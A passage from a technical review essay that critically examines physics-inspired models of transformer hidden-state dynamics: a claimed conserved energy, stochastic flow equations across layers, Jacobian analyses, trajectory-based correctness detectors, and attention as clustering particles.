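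The other discrepancies are mostly minor. The table has 19 rows instead of 20 because the random version of SmolLM2-1.7B is missing. One appendix says the average H of random models ranges from 10 to 15 and another says 12 to 16, but the values in the table range from 9.4 to 15.7. The lowest value comes from SmolLM2-360M, whose random version also varies more than its trained one, an exception the paper doesn't discuss. The paper does discuss Gemma, but the figures it quotes, 12 and 0.4 percent, come from a separate column for variation per trajectory.

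In that column the medians are only 2.3 percent for trained models and 0.5 percent for random ones. If the score measures variation within each continuation, it is the better test of conservation, and E would typically vary by about 20 percent in a trained model. But the description also calls the score an average of averages. If it compares energies already averaged over a continuation, most of the token-to-token variation would have cancelled out.

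### A constant without any dynamics

Normalization keeps K nearly constant by itself, because it gives every hidden state of width d a squared length of about d. For two such states with cosine c between them,

½‖v‖² = d(1 − c)

With a thousand coordinates and unrelated states, this is about 1,000, and K is 6.9. If the cosine were 0.5, K would still be 6.2. The tested models have widths from 576 to 3,072, which gives a K of 6.4 to 8.0 for unrelated states. Tomaz and colleagues report a K of about 7, which suggests that the hidden states were normalized, though they describe them as normalized in one place and raw in another. Trained models also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which shifts K and lets it vary somewhat more.

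V is also nearly constant in an untrained model. If the model gave all 151,936 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary the same probability, V would be 11.9 at every step, regardless of the hidden state. Untrained models come close to this, though random differences in the scores make some tokens more likely than others.

We can estimate H for such a model without assuming any law of motion. We assume a width of 1,536, random unembedding weights with standard deviation 0.02 (a common starting value), and a model that always picks its top token. The largest of 151,936 random scores varies little between draws, so V is about 8.7 ± 0.2. For unrelated hidden states, K is 7.3 ± 0.03. H is then about 16.1 and varies by a little over 1 percent. The random version of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has this width, had an average H of 15.5 and a variation of 2.2 percent. The estimate is close, considering that it treats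 successive hidden states as unrelated.

The paper interprets the random-weight result differently. It treats conservation as a property of the architecture that training weakens in exchange for confident predictions, and it leaves open whether more conservation would be desirable. The constancy probably does come from the architecture, but normalization and near-uniform predictions are enough to produce it without a conservation law.

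They also describe training as a shift into a faster regime, because the average ratio K/V rises from 0.89 to 11.8. But they report that K changes little. The ratio rises because V, which is −ln p, falls from about 8 to between 0.2 and 2.5, and language models are trained to lower −ln p.

If K + V were conserved, as energy is in a pendulum, V would fall whenever K rose. Tomaz and colleagues report no correlation between the two. They could have tested for conservation by pairing each step's K with the V of another step from the same text, then comparing these shuffled sums with the real ones. If the real sums varied less, that would suggest that changes in K and V partly offset each other.

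### The derivation

The theory behind the energy starts from a Lagrangian, L = K − V, which in mechanics is kinetic minus potential energy. Tomaz and colleagues apply the principle of least action to it. Under this principle, a body follows a path along which the action, the total of the Lagrangian over time, doesn't change to first order when the path is varied slightly.

There is a standard recipe for getting the energy from a Lagrangian, which *Benchmarking Energy-Conserving Neural Networks for Learning Dynamics from Data* (2020) states as

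energy = v · ∂L/∂v − L

For an ordinary kinetic energy ½‖v‖², the first term is twice the kinetic energy, and subtracting L leaves kinetic plus potential. When K is instead ln(½‖v‖²), its derivative is 2v/‖v‖², so the first term is always 2 and the energy is 2 − K + V, with the sign of K flipped. On this theory the *ratio* of point perplexity to ½‖v‖² should stay constant, so the model should be less certain when it moves faster, whereas a constant product implies that it is more certain. Even the ratio would be conserved only if the potential did not change over time, and here it changes with every new token.

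The paper's proof of conservation has a sign error. According to the proof, when one hidden state changes slightly, the effects on the neighbouring terms cancel. But substituting the paper's equation of motion leaves −2∇ln p instead of zero. Even if the effects did cancel, this would not prove conservation, because a quantity can be insensitive to a small change in one hidden state and still change from token to token.

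The equation of motion is

2v(t+1)/‖v(t+1)‖² − 2v(t)/‖v(t)‖² = ∇ln p

where ∇ln p is the direction in which the probability of the realized token rises fastest. Both sides can be computed from the hidden states and the unembedding vectors. When ½‖v‖² is about 1,000, the left side can't be longer than 0.09, so the theory makes a definite claim about how steep the probabilities can be. The authors don't report comparing the two sides.

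### Changes from one token to the next

Tomaz and colleagues measured the change in energy at each step and found a median signed change of 0.0002 in trained models and 0.005 in random ones, which they take as confirmation that energy is conserved locally. But the average signed change over a text is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so it is small for any quantity that stays within bounds, such as the temperature over a year of daily measurements.

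The absolute changes are more informative, though hard to interpret. Their medians were 0.012 in trained models and 0.045 in random ones. These can't be changes in E as the paper defines it, since E is in the thousands. If they are changes in H, E changes by only about 1 percent from token to token in trained models, which would be remarkable given how much V varies. E would also be steadier in trained models than in random ones, the reverse of the headline result. The paper notes the contrast without explaining it. It also reports a correlation of 0.9996 between model size and energy drift in the SmolLM family, but the p-value of 0.018 implies only three data points.

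A further experiment sampled points along a straight line from one hidden state to the next and recorded which token scored highest at each point. Each line passed through an average of 2.9 different top-scoring tokens in trained models and 3.6 in random ones. The paper interprets this as travel between neighbouring attractors, regions that draw nearby states in. However, the experiment only applied the readout to the sampled points, so it couldn't show that these regions draw states in.

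### Steering toward a chosen token

The practical part of the proposal is a method called Jacobian steering. To make a target token more likely, it moves the final hidden state along

g = u(target) − Σ p(j)u(j)

the target's unembedding vector minus the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. It repeats this in small steps until the target's probability passes a threshold.

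In the test, SmolLM2-135M-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct received the first 50 tokens of each of 50 Wikipedia articles and were steered toward the actual next token. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then rated the ten most likely tokens from 1 to 10. Steering raised the average rating from 4.84 to 7.61 for the smaller model and from 7.33 to 8.22 for the larger.

Steering used the correct token, though, which the unsteered model did not have. A rater should prefer a list containing the word from the Wikipedia text, however it got there. The paper acknowledges that the real tokens often reflect more information than the model's own choices. A simple control would have been to put the correct token at the top of the unsteered list and have GPT-4.1 rate that. GPT-4.1 also rated only lists of single tokens, although the abstract refers to better continuations.

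Steering doesn't depend on whether E is conserved. The vector g is the gradient of ln p, so by elementary calculus, a small change to the hidden state along g raises ln p more than a change of the same length in any other direction. The paper's minimal-action argument reaches the same direction by counting only the length of the added change, although the paper's Lagrangian applies to the whole step from the previous token. According to the abstract, steering kept the energy nearly constant in both models, but the results contain no energy measurements under steering.

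### Least action and attention

Other physical accounts concern attention, and most of them describe an energy that falls. Attention weights a₁, a₂, … computed from scores s₁, s₂, … are the unique positive weights adding up to one that minimize

F = Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ − Σ aᵢsᵢ

Physicists call this a free energy. The first sum favours spreading the weights evenly, and the second favours putting more weight on high scores. The result holds for any scores, so it applies equally to trained and untrained models.

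Under stronger assumptions the hidden states move downhill too. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) treats an attention layer as one step of gradient descent on a free energy, provided that the value matrix is proportional to the product of the query and key matrices and that the vectors lie on a sphere. In *Inexact calculus of variations on the hyperspherical tangent bundle* (2025), a Lagrangian is chosen so that a token's path across layers follows the steepest descent of a potential energy, which therefore never increases. (Models of tokens as clustering particles have an energy of this kind as well.)

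Bethencourt de León and Holm (2026), in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics*, combine the two pictures. The hidden states have momenta and obey Hamilton's equations, which on their own would conserve energy, while the attention weights relax toward the minimum of the free energy. The combined system loses energy according to a law that they prove. Their results are theorems about these equations and don't establish whether a trained transformer follows them.

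A least-action theory from early 2026 treats attention as a gas, with an equation of state that relates context length to temperature and information density. No one has tested its predictions in a trained model. Its numerical support is a simulation in which a constant stabilizes as the context grows, but the constant was defined by rearranging the equation of state, so using its stability as evidence for the theory is partly circular.

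## The forward pass as a flow: average path, noise and response to perturbation

Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, so physicists describe how the gas moves on average and how widely its molecules scatter around that average. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, take this approach to the paths of hidden states across layers. They run thousands of prompts through a model and fit one equation to all the paths together, rather than proposing a law for each path, such as a geodesic equation. Two later studies examine what happens to a hidden state when it is pushed off its usual path.

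### A bundle of paths

The main experiment uses GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, 355 million weights and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. Sarfati and colleagues cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens, ignoring sentence boundaries, and typically used 3,000 to 14,000 of them as prompts. For each prompt they recorded the hidden state of the last token after every layer, because the model predicts the next word from that token. The paths traced by these hidden states stayed close together, and the states from different layers formed separate clusters along them.

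To find out how many dimensions the bundle fills, the researchers applied the singular value decomposition, which is like PCA without subtracting the average first, to the hidden states at each layer. It gives perpendicular directions, the singular vectors, each with a singular value that measures how far the hidden states extend along it. The researchers then kept only the directions with the largest singular values after every layer and checked how much the model's output probabilities changed. With 256 of the 1,024 directions kept, the change was only about 10 percent of the difference between unrelated prompts.

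The leading directions turn slowly from layer to layer, so no fixed set of 256 would work for the whole model. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the paths follow a low-dimensional curved manifold, which looks like a ribbon when plotted in three coordinates. Their test usefully measures the effect on the output, but it shows only that each layer needs about a quarter of the dimensions. The hidden states could fill that quarter in any way, so the test does not establish that they lie on such a manifold.

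The paths also form a bundle partly because every recorded token was the 50th in its chunk, so GPT-2 added the same position vector to all of them at the start. When the researchers fed in random tokens instead of *Walden*, the paths clustered around a similar route, although a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart at every layer. The route that all the prompts share therefore depends little on their meaning.

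### Rotation, stretching and noise

The next step was to predict where a hidden state will be τ layers after layer t. The proposed equation is

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ)

The columns of R(t) are the singular vectors at layer t, so R(t)ᵀx(t) gives the coordinates of the hidden state along them. The diagonal matrix Λ multiplies the i-th coordinate by σᵢ(t+τ)/σᵢ(t), the factor by which the bundle widens or narrows in that direction. R(t+τ) then builds a hidden state from the new coordinates and the singular vectors at layer t+τ. The equation rotates and stretches the whole cloud of hidden states, and each prompt keeps its relative place in the cloud.

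The last term, w, is whatever the rotation and stretching get wrong. Sarfati and colleagues computed this error for every pair of layers and found that it averaged zero and followed a bell curve, except in the early layers. They model each coordinate of w as an independent random number with variance

α exp(λ(t+τ))

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the measured variance gave estimates of α = 0.64 and λ = 0.18 for GPT-2 medium, so the variance grows by about 20 percent per layer.

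A model has no hidden states between its layers, but one can interpolate R and the singular values and treat depth as continuous. The equation then becomes

dx = [Ṙ Rᵀ + R Ṡ Rᵀ] x dt + √(αλ exp(λt)) dW

A dot marks a rate of change with depth, and S is the diagonal matrix of the logarithms of the singular values. The first term in brackets rotates the cloud and the second stretches it. W is a Wiener process, which models a particle that receives tiny independent kicks. Physicists call this kind of equation a Langevin equation and use it to describe the motion of pollen grains in water.

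The same prompt always produces the same path through a transformer, as the paper stresses, whereas a pollen grain is pushed around by molecules that nobody tracks. The noise term stands for everything that the fitted map leaves out, including the nonlinear part of each layer's computation and the information that attention brings in from the other 49 tokens, which the last token's hidden state alone doesn't determine. So the average path describes what the prompts have in common, while the noise contains the differences between them, including whether the next word should be "pond" or "railroad". Sarfati and colleagues also suspect that the meaning lies in this individual variation.

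### How well the equation fits

Taken as a whole, the cloud of extrapolated hidden states seems to fit the real one very well. A linear classifier trained to distinguish real states from extrapolated ones was right on 46 to 61 percent of held-out examples, where guessing gives 50 percent. Its accuracy was 48 percent for predictions from layer 12 to layer 13 and 56 percent for predictions from layer 12 to layer 21. Simulations of the continuous equation from layer 12 to layer 16 also matched the outlines of the real cloud in the four leading directions.

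But the map was almost bound to pass this test. It takes its directions and widths from the later layer, so the extrapolated cloud has the same extent in every direction as the real one. A linear classifier mostly detects differences in average position, and the map largely preserves the average position too, because the first singular vector of a tight bundle points roughly at its average. The classifier doesn't test whether each prompt ends up at its own place in the cloud, which the construction doesn't guarantee.

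The noise formula suggests that the map predicts individual positions poorly. The variance depends on the target layer, t+τ, and not on the starting layer, so a prediction for a given layer is as uncertain from one layer back as from ten. In a real diffusion, uncertainty starts at zero and builds up. The continuous equation behaves that way, but as a result it adds only about a sixth of the measured variance over a single layer of GPT-2. One likely reason for the poor predictions is that singular vectors with nearly equal singular values are close to arbitrary. They can mix from one layer to the next, and the map then assigns a prompt's coordinates to the wrong directions.

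A second inconsistency is that rotation and stretching already reproduce the width of the cloud, so adding independent noise must make it too wide. The published simulations wouldn't reveal this, because the noise has the same size in every direction and the plots show the leading directions, where the cloud is widest. A more informative test would compare the error for each prompt with that of a simpler model, such as one in which the hidden state doesn't move.

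The equation also takes many more numbers to specify than its short form suggests. The noise has two parameters, but each of the 24 layers has its own rotation, and a rotation in 1,024 dimensions takes about 524,000 numbers. The rotations together take 12.6 million, equal to 3.5 percent of the number of weights in the model.

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, and found the same pattern in the middle layers. For Llama 2, the paper gives α as −5.4, but a factor in a variance can't be negative, so this may be its logarithm. The statistics deviated from the formula in the first few layers of every model. In Mistral and both Llama 3.2 models, the last layer also produced much larger errors than the formula predicts. The authors conjecture that fine-tuning changed the outermost layers most, but they didn't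 compare models before and after fine-tuning.

In a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the paths were straight and almost parallel, the errors were far from Gaussian, and their variance didn't follow the exponential formula. When only layers 13 to 24 had random weights, the paths jittered around the point where layer 12 had left them. The pattern therefore comes from training. However, this control would give the same result for many other descriptions, because random layers at their usual starting scale barely move a hidden state that trained layers have already made large.

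### Moving a hidden state off its path

If the average path were a stable channel, a hidden state pushed out of it would return. Fernando and Guitchounts tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in 2025, in the same study that counted rotations. They laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane of the first two principal components. At layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31, they replaced the hidden state with each grid point in turn and tracked it through the next 12 half-layers (each one attention or feed-forward block).

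States perturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 ended up nearer to the original path and less scattered. Those perturbed at layer 0 often finished far away, and those perturbed at layer 31 did worst. The paper's abstract places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers, but in these results it appears in the middle layers. The failure at layer 31 means little, since Llama 3.1 8B's layers are numbered 0 to 31 and a state perturbed at the last one has almost no layers left in which to return.

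The experiment used a single prompt, HAL's refusal from *2001: A Space Odyssey* ("I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."), and had no random-weight control. It also can't distinguish an attractor, which would shrink a displaced state's distance to the original path, from a drift shared by all states. If every hidden state, displaced or not, received the same large correction at each layer, all the arrows in the plot would point along the average path. The original displacement would soon look small compared with the distance travelled, even though the states had not moved closer together. The paper reports that the error was lower for the middle layers than for the others, which is a different comparison from whether the distance to the original path shrank.

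Even a true return within the plane would cover only two of 4,096 dimensions. Every grid point has average values in the other 4,094, so the replacement removes nearly everything specific to the prompt.

### What a small push does at each layer

A Jacobian gives the response to a small push in any direction. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the full Jacobian of every layer for 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. For OLMo, they also had the random starting weights and a checkpoint from partway through training, so they could see which properties were learned.

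They began with the eigenvalues of each layer's average Jacobian. A real eigenvalue belongs to a direction that the layer only stretches or shrinks. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair belongs to a plane that the layer rotates as well as stretches. About 98 percent of the eigenvalues were complex in every layer of every model, and the paper concludes that trained transformers send information through rotations at every depth. However, a random matrix gives nearly the same result. An n × n matrix of independent, normally distributed entries has on average about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4,096 that is about 51, which leaves 98.8 percent complex. Adding the identity matrix for the residual connection shifts every eigenvalue by 1, which doesn't change how many are complex.

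The sizes of the eigenvalues are more informative. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17 to 30 percent had a magnitude above 1, so most directions shrink. This fits the better recovery from layers 7 and 15 in the 2025 experiment. But at every depth some directions grow, so no layer brings all nearby states closer together.

Eigenvalues can also understate how much a matrix stretches a vector in a single step. The matrix with rows (0.5, 5) and (0, 0.5) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, but it turns the vector (0, 1) into (5, 0.5), which is about five times as long. This is possible because the direction it amplifies most, roughly the second axis, comes out along a different one, roughly the first. Such a matrix is called non-normal, and symmetric matrices are never non-normal.

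Self-alignment measures the property by comparing the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions it sends them to. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated in 4,096 dimensions.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, random weights | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
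| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, trained | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The paper describes this as a shift from rotation in the early layers to near-symmetry in the late ones. "Rotation" is a loose word here, because a pure rotation is a normal matrix and amplifies nothing. A low score means the layer reads from some directions and writes to different ones.

Near-symmetry in the late layers comes largely from the residual connection. With the identity matrix removed from the Jacobian, self-alignment in Llama stayed below about 0.2 at every layer. The paper says this result rules out the identity as the explanation, but then attributes the symmetry to the identity's growing dominance. Its measurements support the second statement, since the layer's own contribution to the size of the Jacobian falls from a ratio of 0.96 to 0.52 with depth. Normalization is a probable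 cause of this fall, because it makes a perturbation of fixed size affect a block less as the hidden state grows with depth.

The OLMo checkpoints support the same interpretation. With random weights, every layer after the first few is already almost symmetric because it is close to the identity. Training moves the early and middle layers away from symmetry and changes the late ones less. The models therefore learn to read and write in different directions in the first two thirds of their layers.

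These directions do not obviously link neighbouring layers. The leading outputs of one layer overlapped with the leading inputs of the next about as much as random directions would in Llama, and only twice that much in trained OLMo. This is compatible with Aubry and colleagues' finding that trained layers resemble one another, because they compared inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs. But it is harder to extend their simple picture, in which every layer stretches the same direction, beyond a few directions.

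### A funnel through the layers

Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives the effect of a small change in the first layer's input on the final hidden state. Fernando and Guitchounts summarized each product by its effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th squared singular value divided by the sum of all of them. If a matrix scales k orthogonal directions equally, keeps them orthogonal, and maps the rest to zero, its effective rank is k.

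In Llama, the effective rank was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. For the product of Gemma's 42 layers, it was 5.9. OLMo's effective rank fell from 326 with random weights to 42 after training. The text calls this a drop of two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about eight. The real factor may well be larger, because the calculation kept at most 512 singular values, which capped the untrained figure.

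A low effective rank means that the output is far more sensitive to a few input directions than to the rest, but a large enough change along a less sensitive direction still changes the output. For example, a matrix that multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves 99 others unchanged preserves all 100, yet its effective rank is about 20. Effective rank therefore doesn't support the paper's inference that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end, and that this limits how many features one forward pass can carry.

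To find the source of the funnel, the authors split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a non-normal remainder, then scaled only the remainder. Removing it raised the effective rank of the full product from 7.1 to 45 in Llama, from 56 to 314 in OLMo and from 5.9 to 39 in Gemma. Doubling it lowered the rank further, to 2.5 in Llama. Random matrices of the same size as the remainder didn't produce a funnel, and the effective rank was 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. The procedure had almost no effect in the untrained OLMo. The funnel therefore depends on the particular way trained layers send amplified directions into other directions.

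These edits changed matrices, not a running model, so they don't show how the funnel affects the model's predictions. The Jacobians also leave out context, because the last token's hidden state, though taken from a real passage, went through each layer with no other tokens to attend to. Attention then puts all its weight on the token itself, whatever the query and key. The results describe the feed-forward block and the value and output matrices well, but they omit how a perturbation can change what a token picks up from the rest of the text.

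### Predicting correctness from motion

If the flow reflects the model's reasoning, it might show whether an answer is right. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026). They gave the model a question followed by one candidate answer and recorded every token's displacements, the changes in its hidden state from one layer to the next. They used displacements instead of the hidden states themselves because subtraction cancels whatever stays the same between layers, such as the word's identity, and keeps what the layer adds.

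The researchers tested simple measures of motion on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, including step length, its rate of change, turning angles and total path length. Step length did best, but no measure consistently separated right from wrong answers across benchmarks, even though the researchers chose the rules knowing the correct answers. This is a reason to be cautious about the idea that bending marks reasoning.

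They then trained an LSTM, a small recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the displacements. With Llama, the LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scored 82.2 percent there and averaged 79.3 percent on eight other benchmarks. A linear probe on the middle layer scored 75.3 percent on ARC-Challenge and averaged 70.5 percent on the others. With Qwen2.5-14B, the LSTM scored 83.7 percent when transferred to three other benchmarks, and the probe scored 74.7 percent. One Llama result looks strange, because the LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge did better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, than one trained on BoolQ (96.9 versus 85.1 percent).

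The comparison with the probe mixes motion with other advantages, because the probe sees one hidden state and the LSTM sees the whole grid of tokens and layers. A fairer comparison gives the same LSTM the hidden states instead of the displacements. Damirchi and colleagues ran it for three training sets, with these average accuracies on the other benchmarks:

| Trained on | Linear probe | LSTM, hidden states | LSTM, displacements |
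|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 83.6 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 69.9 | 76.8 |

Displacements do clearly better in one case, clearly worse in another and equally well in the third. In a test on toxic language, they transferred better in three of four models, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and slightly worse in the fourth. So most of the gain over the probe comes from using the whole grid. Order also matters, since a network given the same displacements without their order transferred 4 to 6 points worse than the LSTM.

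### Does motion leave something out?

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026), a reply from the same institute in Adelaide, argues that displacements do not fully determine the computation, because the same update can mean different things at different locations. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A token's displacements add up to its final hidden state minus its initial embedding, so only the starting point is missing. The reply can, however, test whether a small network uses location well when it has to reconstruct it.

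Its detector keeps the LSTM and adds two restricted views of the hidden states at six layers. One assigns the answer's last token to the nearest of 128 learned regions. The other discards the length of each hidden state and compresses its direction to eight numbers. The views are restricted because a full hidden state also contains information about the answer's wording, which a detector may use as a shortcut. A regression could recover 8.6 percent of the variance in wording from a last-token hidden state and 0.7 percent from displacements.

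In the reply, a question counts as answered correctly only if the right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The motion-only LSTM scores 62.2 percent on ARC-Challenge in the reply and 82.2 percent in the original paper, so accuracies from the two papers aren't comparable. The reply's average accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B on benchmarks outside the training set were as follows.

| Trained on | Linear probe | Motion only | Motion and location |
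|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1 | 63.2 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0 | 67.0 | 73.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Social IQa | 55.3 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 45.6 | 58.2 | 66.7 |

Motion still transfers better than the probe in five of six cases, which supports the original finding. Location adds 7 to 12 points. Making the LSTM four times as wide didn't close the gap, so extra capacity doesn't explain it. The combined detector also beat motion alone by 9 to 19 points on factual questions it hadn't trained on. But on three of those four factual sets, choosing the answer that Llama gives the highest probability worked better than any of the detectors.

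Both papers refer to valid reasoning, but the models in these tests don't write out any reasoning. The detectors learn to recognize correct answers. Neither paper changes a hidden state to test whether the model uses the signal, though Damirchi and colleagues list such interventions as future work.

The reply also addresses the reverse question of whether motion adds anything to location. In a variant with a separate output for each part, the direction reader alone scored 73.2 percent on ARC-Challenge, motion alone 59.4 and the combination 75.1. On Story Cloze, where the task is to choose the ending of a short story, the scores were 94.8, 81.6 and 96.1, in the same order, so motion adds little on these two datasets. On VitaminC, which asks whether a passage supports a claim, motion scored 60.3 percent and direction 53.1, and motion alone was correct on 281 questions that both location readers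 missed. Because all the parts were trained together, these scores may understate what a detector trained only on location could do.

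## Tokens as interacting particles that cluster

The flow equation in the previous section followed one token and treated the influence of the others as noise. Other work studies how tokens influence one another. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) describes tokens as particles that attract one another as they pass through the layers. For a simplified transformer, one can prove that this attraction eventually brings all the particles to a single point.

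### Attraction on a sphere

Normalization gives every hidden state roughly the same length, so only its direction can change. The model therefore represents each token as a point x on a sphere of radius 1, in as many dimensions as the hidden state has. Depth is continuous and plays the role of time. Token i moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ), with aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ)

The sum is a weighted average of all the tokens, including token i itself. Pᵢ removes the part of this average that points along xᵢ, which keeps the token on the sphere. The number β sets how selective attention is. At β = 0 every token gets the same weight, and at large β nearly all the weight goes to the closest tokens.

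This is single-head attention with no feed-forward block and with the query, key and value matrices all set to the identity. The model also leaves out the learned factors by which normalization multiplies each coordinate. This is a mild simplification for at least ALBERT XLarge, a relative of BERT that reuses the same weights at every layer, because its factors are nearly constant, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008.

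Geshkovski and colleagues define an interaction energy for n tokens,

E = (1/(2βn²)) Σᵢⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

and show that it never decreases as the tokens move. It is highest when all the tokens coincide and lowest when they are spread evenly over the sphere. (Physicists would usually flip the sign and say that the energy falls.) Unlike the supposedly conserved energy of Tomaz and colleagues, it describes a whole text at one depth. Its direction of change depends on the value matrix. If that matrix is minus the identity, the tokens repel each other and E falls.

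### Three tokens and one layer

For example, suppose three tokens lie on a circle at 0, 60 and 150 degrees, with β = 1. For each token, a layer computes a weighted average of all three, adds it to the token and rescales the result to length 1. For the token at 0 degrees, the dot products with the three tokens are 1, 0.5 and −0.87. Their exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 0.42, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.57, 0.34 and 0.09. The weighted average is the point (0.66, 0.34). Adding it to (1, 0) gives (1.66, 0.34), which lies at 11.6 degrees.

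| Token | Angle before | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 11.6° |
| B | 60° | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 57.3° |
| C | 150° | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 139.4° |

The gaps shrink from 60 and 90 degrees to about 46 and 82 degrees. Token B moves toward A, its closer neighbour, even though C pulls it the other way. The energy rises from 0.79 to 0.86, and it would be 1.36 if the three tokens coincided.

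### The clustering theorem

In three or more dimensions, for any number of tokens and any β, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at one point. Geshkovski and colleagues credit this general result to other mathematicians. The exceptions have probability zero, such as two tokens at exactly opposite points, which have no sideways pull on each other and never move. On a circle, the known proofs cover only β up to 1 and β above a threshold that grows with the square of the number of tokens.

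The theorem assumes identity matrices, no feed-forward block and unlimited depth, but part of it holds for more general weight matrices. If all the tokens lie in one hemisphere, attention can't pull the token furthest from the hemisphere's pole any further away, because it takes a positively weighted average of tokens that are all at least as close to the pole. The region that contains the tokens therefore never grows, and the paper shows that it shrinks to a point exponentially fast. The argument needs only positive attention weights, so the query and key matrices can be anything, but the value matrix still has to be the identity.

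Random points always fit in a hemisphere if there are at least as many dimensions as points. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so this covers texts of up to 768 tokens. At 1,536 tokens, the probability that random points fit is exactly one half. Real token embeddings aren't random, but the condition is clearly not unusual.

The depth needed for collapse depends strongly on β. For tokens that start mutually perpendicular, as random ones nearly do in high dimensions, the paper derives a single equation for the cosine between any two of them. With 32 tokens, the cosine reaches 0.999 after 5.3 units of time at β = 1 and after about 179 units at β = 9. One unit corresponds roughly to one layer of the kind in the example above, so the tokens in a model with a few dozen such layers would collapse at β = 1 but hardly begin to at β = 9.

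The paper also treats the final arrangement of the tokens as the probability distribution of the next word, and raises the concern that a single cluster would allow no variety. This is a loose description of language models, since even a single hidden state can spread probability over many words. Collapse would instead be a problem because the model would make the same prediction at every position in the text.

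### Clusters that last

In simulations on the circle, the tokens quickly gather into a few groups, which then stay almost still for a long time. Physicists call such a state metastable. The published examples show two groups at β = 4 and three at β = 9.

A calculation with two equal groups of tokens at right angles shows where the two speeds come from. Each token gives the other group a total weight of 1/(1 + e^β), which is also its speed toward that group in radians per unit of time. The speed is 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.00012 at β = 9, about 2,200 times slower. Raising β doesn't slow tokens that are already very close together, because at any β each gives the other nearly as much weight as it gives itself. The gap between two such tokens halves about every 0.7 units of time, so when attention is selective (high β), nearby tokens merge long before distant groups do.

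Geshkovski and colleagues left a proof of metastability as an open problem. *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (2024) addresses it for both this model and a variant without the normalizing denominator. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) treats the limit of very many tokens and relates the clusters to β, the dimension and the depth, under assumptions it calls "still far from realistic". Metastability is also central to Rigollet's later overview, *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), which adds that the choice of normalization changes how fast the tokens contract.

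Those models let every token attend to every other, as BERT does. For decoders such as GPT-2, *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that the tokens still eventually collapse to one point. With identity matrices, they collapse to the first token's position, because the first token attends only to itself and so never moves. In one simulation, 200 particles formed seven clusters by time 150, which had barely moved by time 500. The time to full collapse grows at least exponentially with the square root of β, so the paper argues that the temporary clusters matter more in practice than the final state. This seems right, since transformers have finite depth.

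The clusters are temporary because attention weights are never exactly zero. In Krause's model of opinion formation, people ignore anyone whose views are too far from their own, so separate camps can last forever. *Krause Synchronization Transformers* (ICML 2026) builds this rule into attention to keep tokens from blending together in deep models. Permanent clusters may also be possible without such a cutoff if the number of tokens and the dimension both go to infinity. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) studies that limit in a model where tokens don't attend to themselves. It finds many clustered fixed points, but also finds that tokens collapse when attention is broad.

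### Pure attention loses rank

The idea that attention makes tokens alike is older than the particle model. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) studied networks that consist only of attention. Without the residual connection, each layer replaces a token with a weighted average instead of adding the average to it. They stacked the hidden states of a text into a matrix with one row per token. If all the rows are equal, the matrix has rank 1. The distance from this state, called the residual, measures how much the tokens still differ.

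The residual shrinks unusually fast. When tokens are similar, their queries are similar too, so they distribute attention almost identically. Differences between tokens affect the attention scores twice, through the query and the key, and affect the output again through the values being averaged. The new residual is therefore at most a constant times the cube of the old one. If the constant is 1 and the residual starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then about 0.002, then about 0.000000007.

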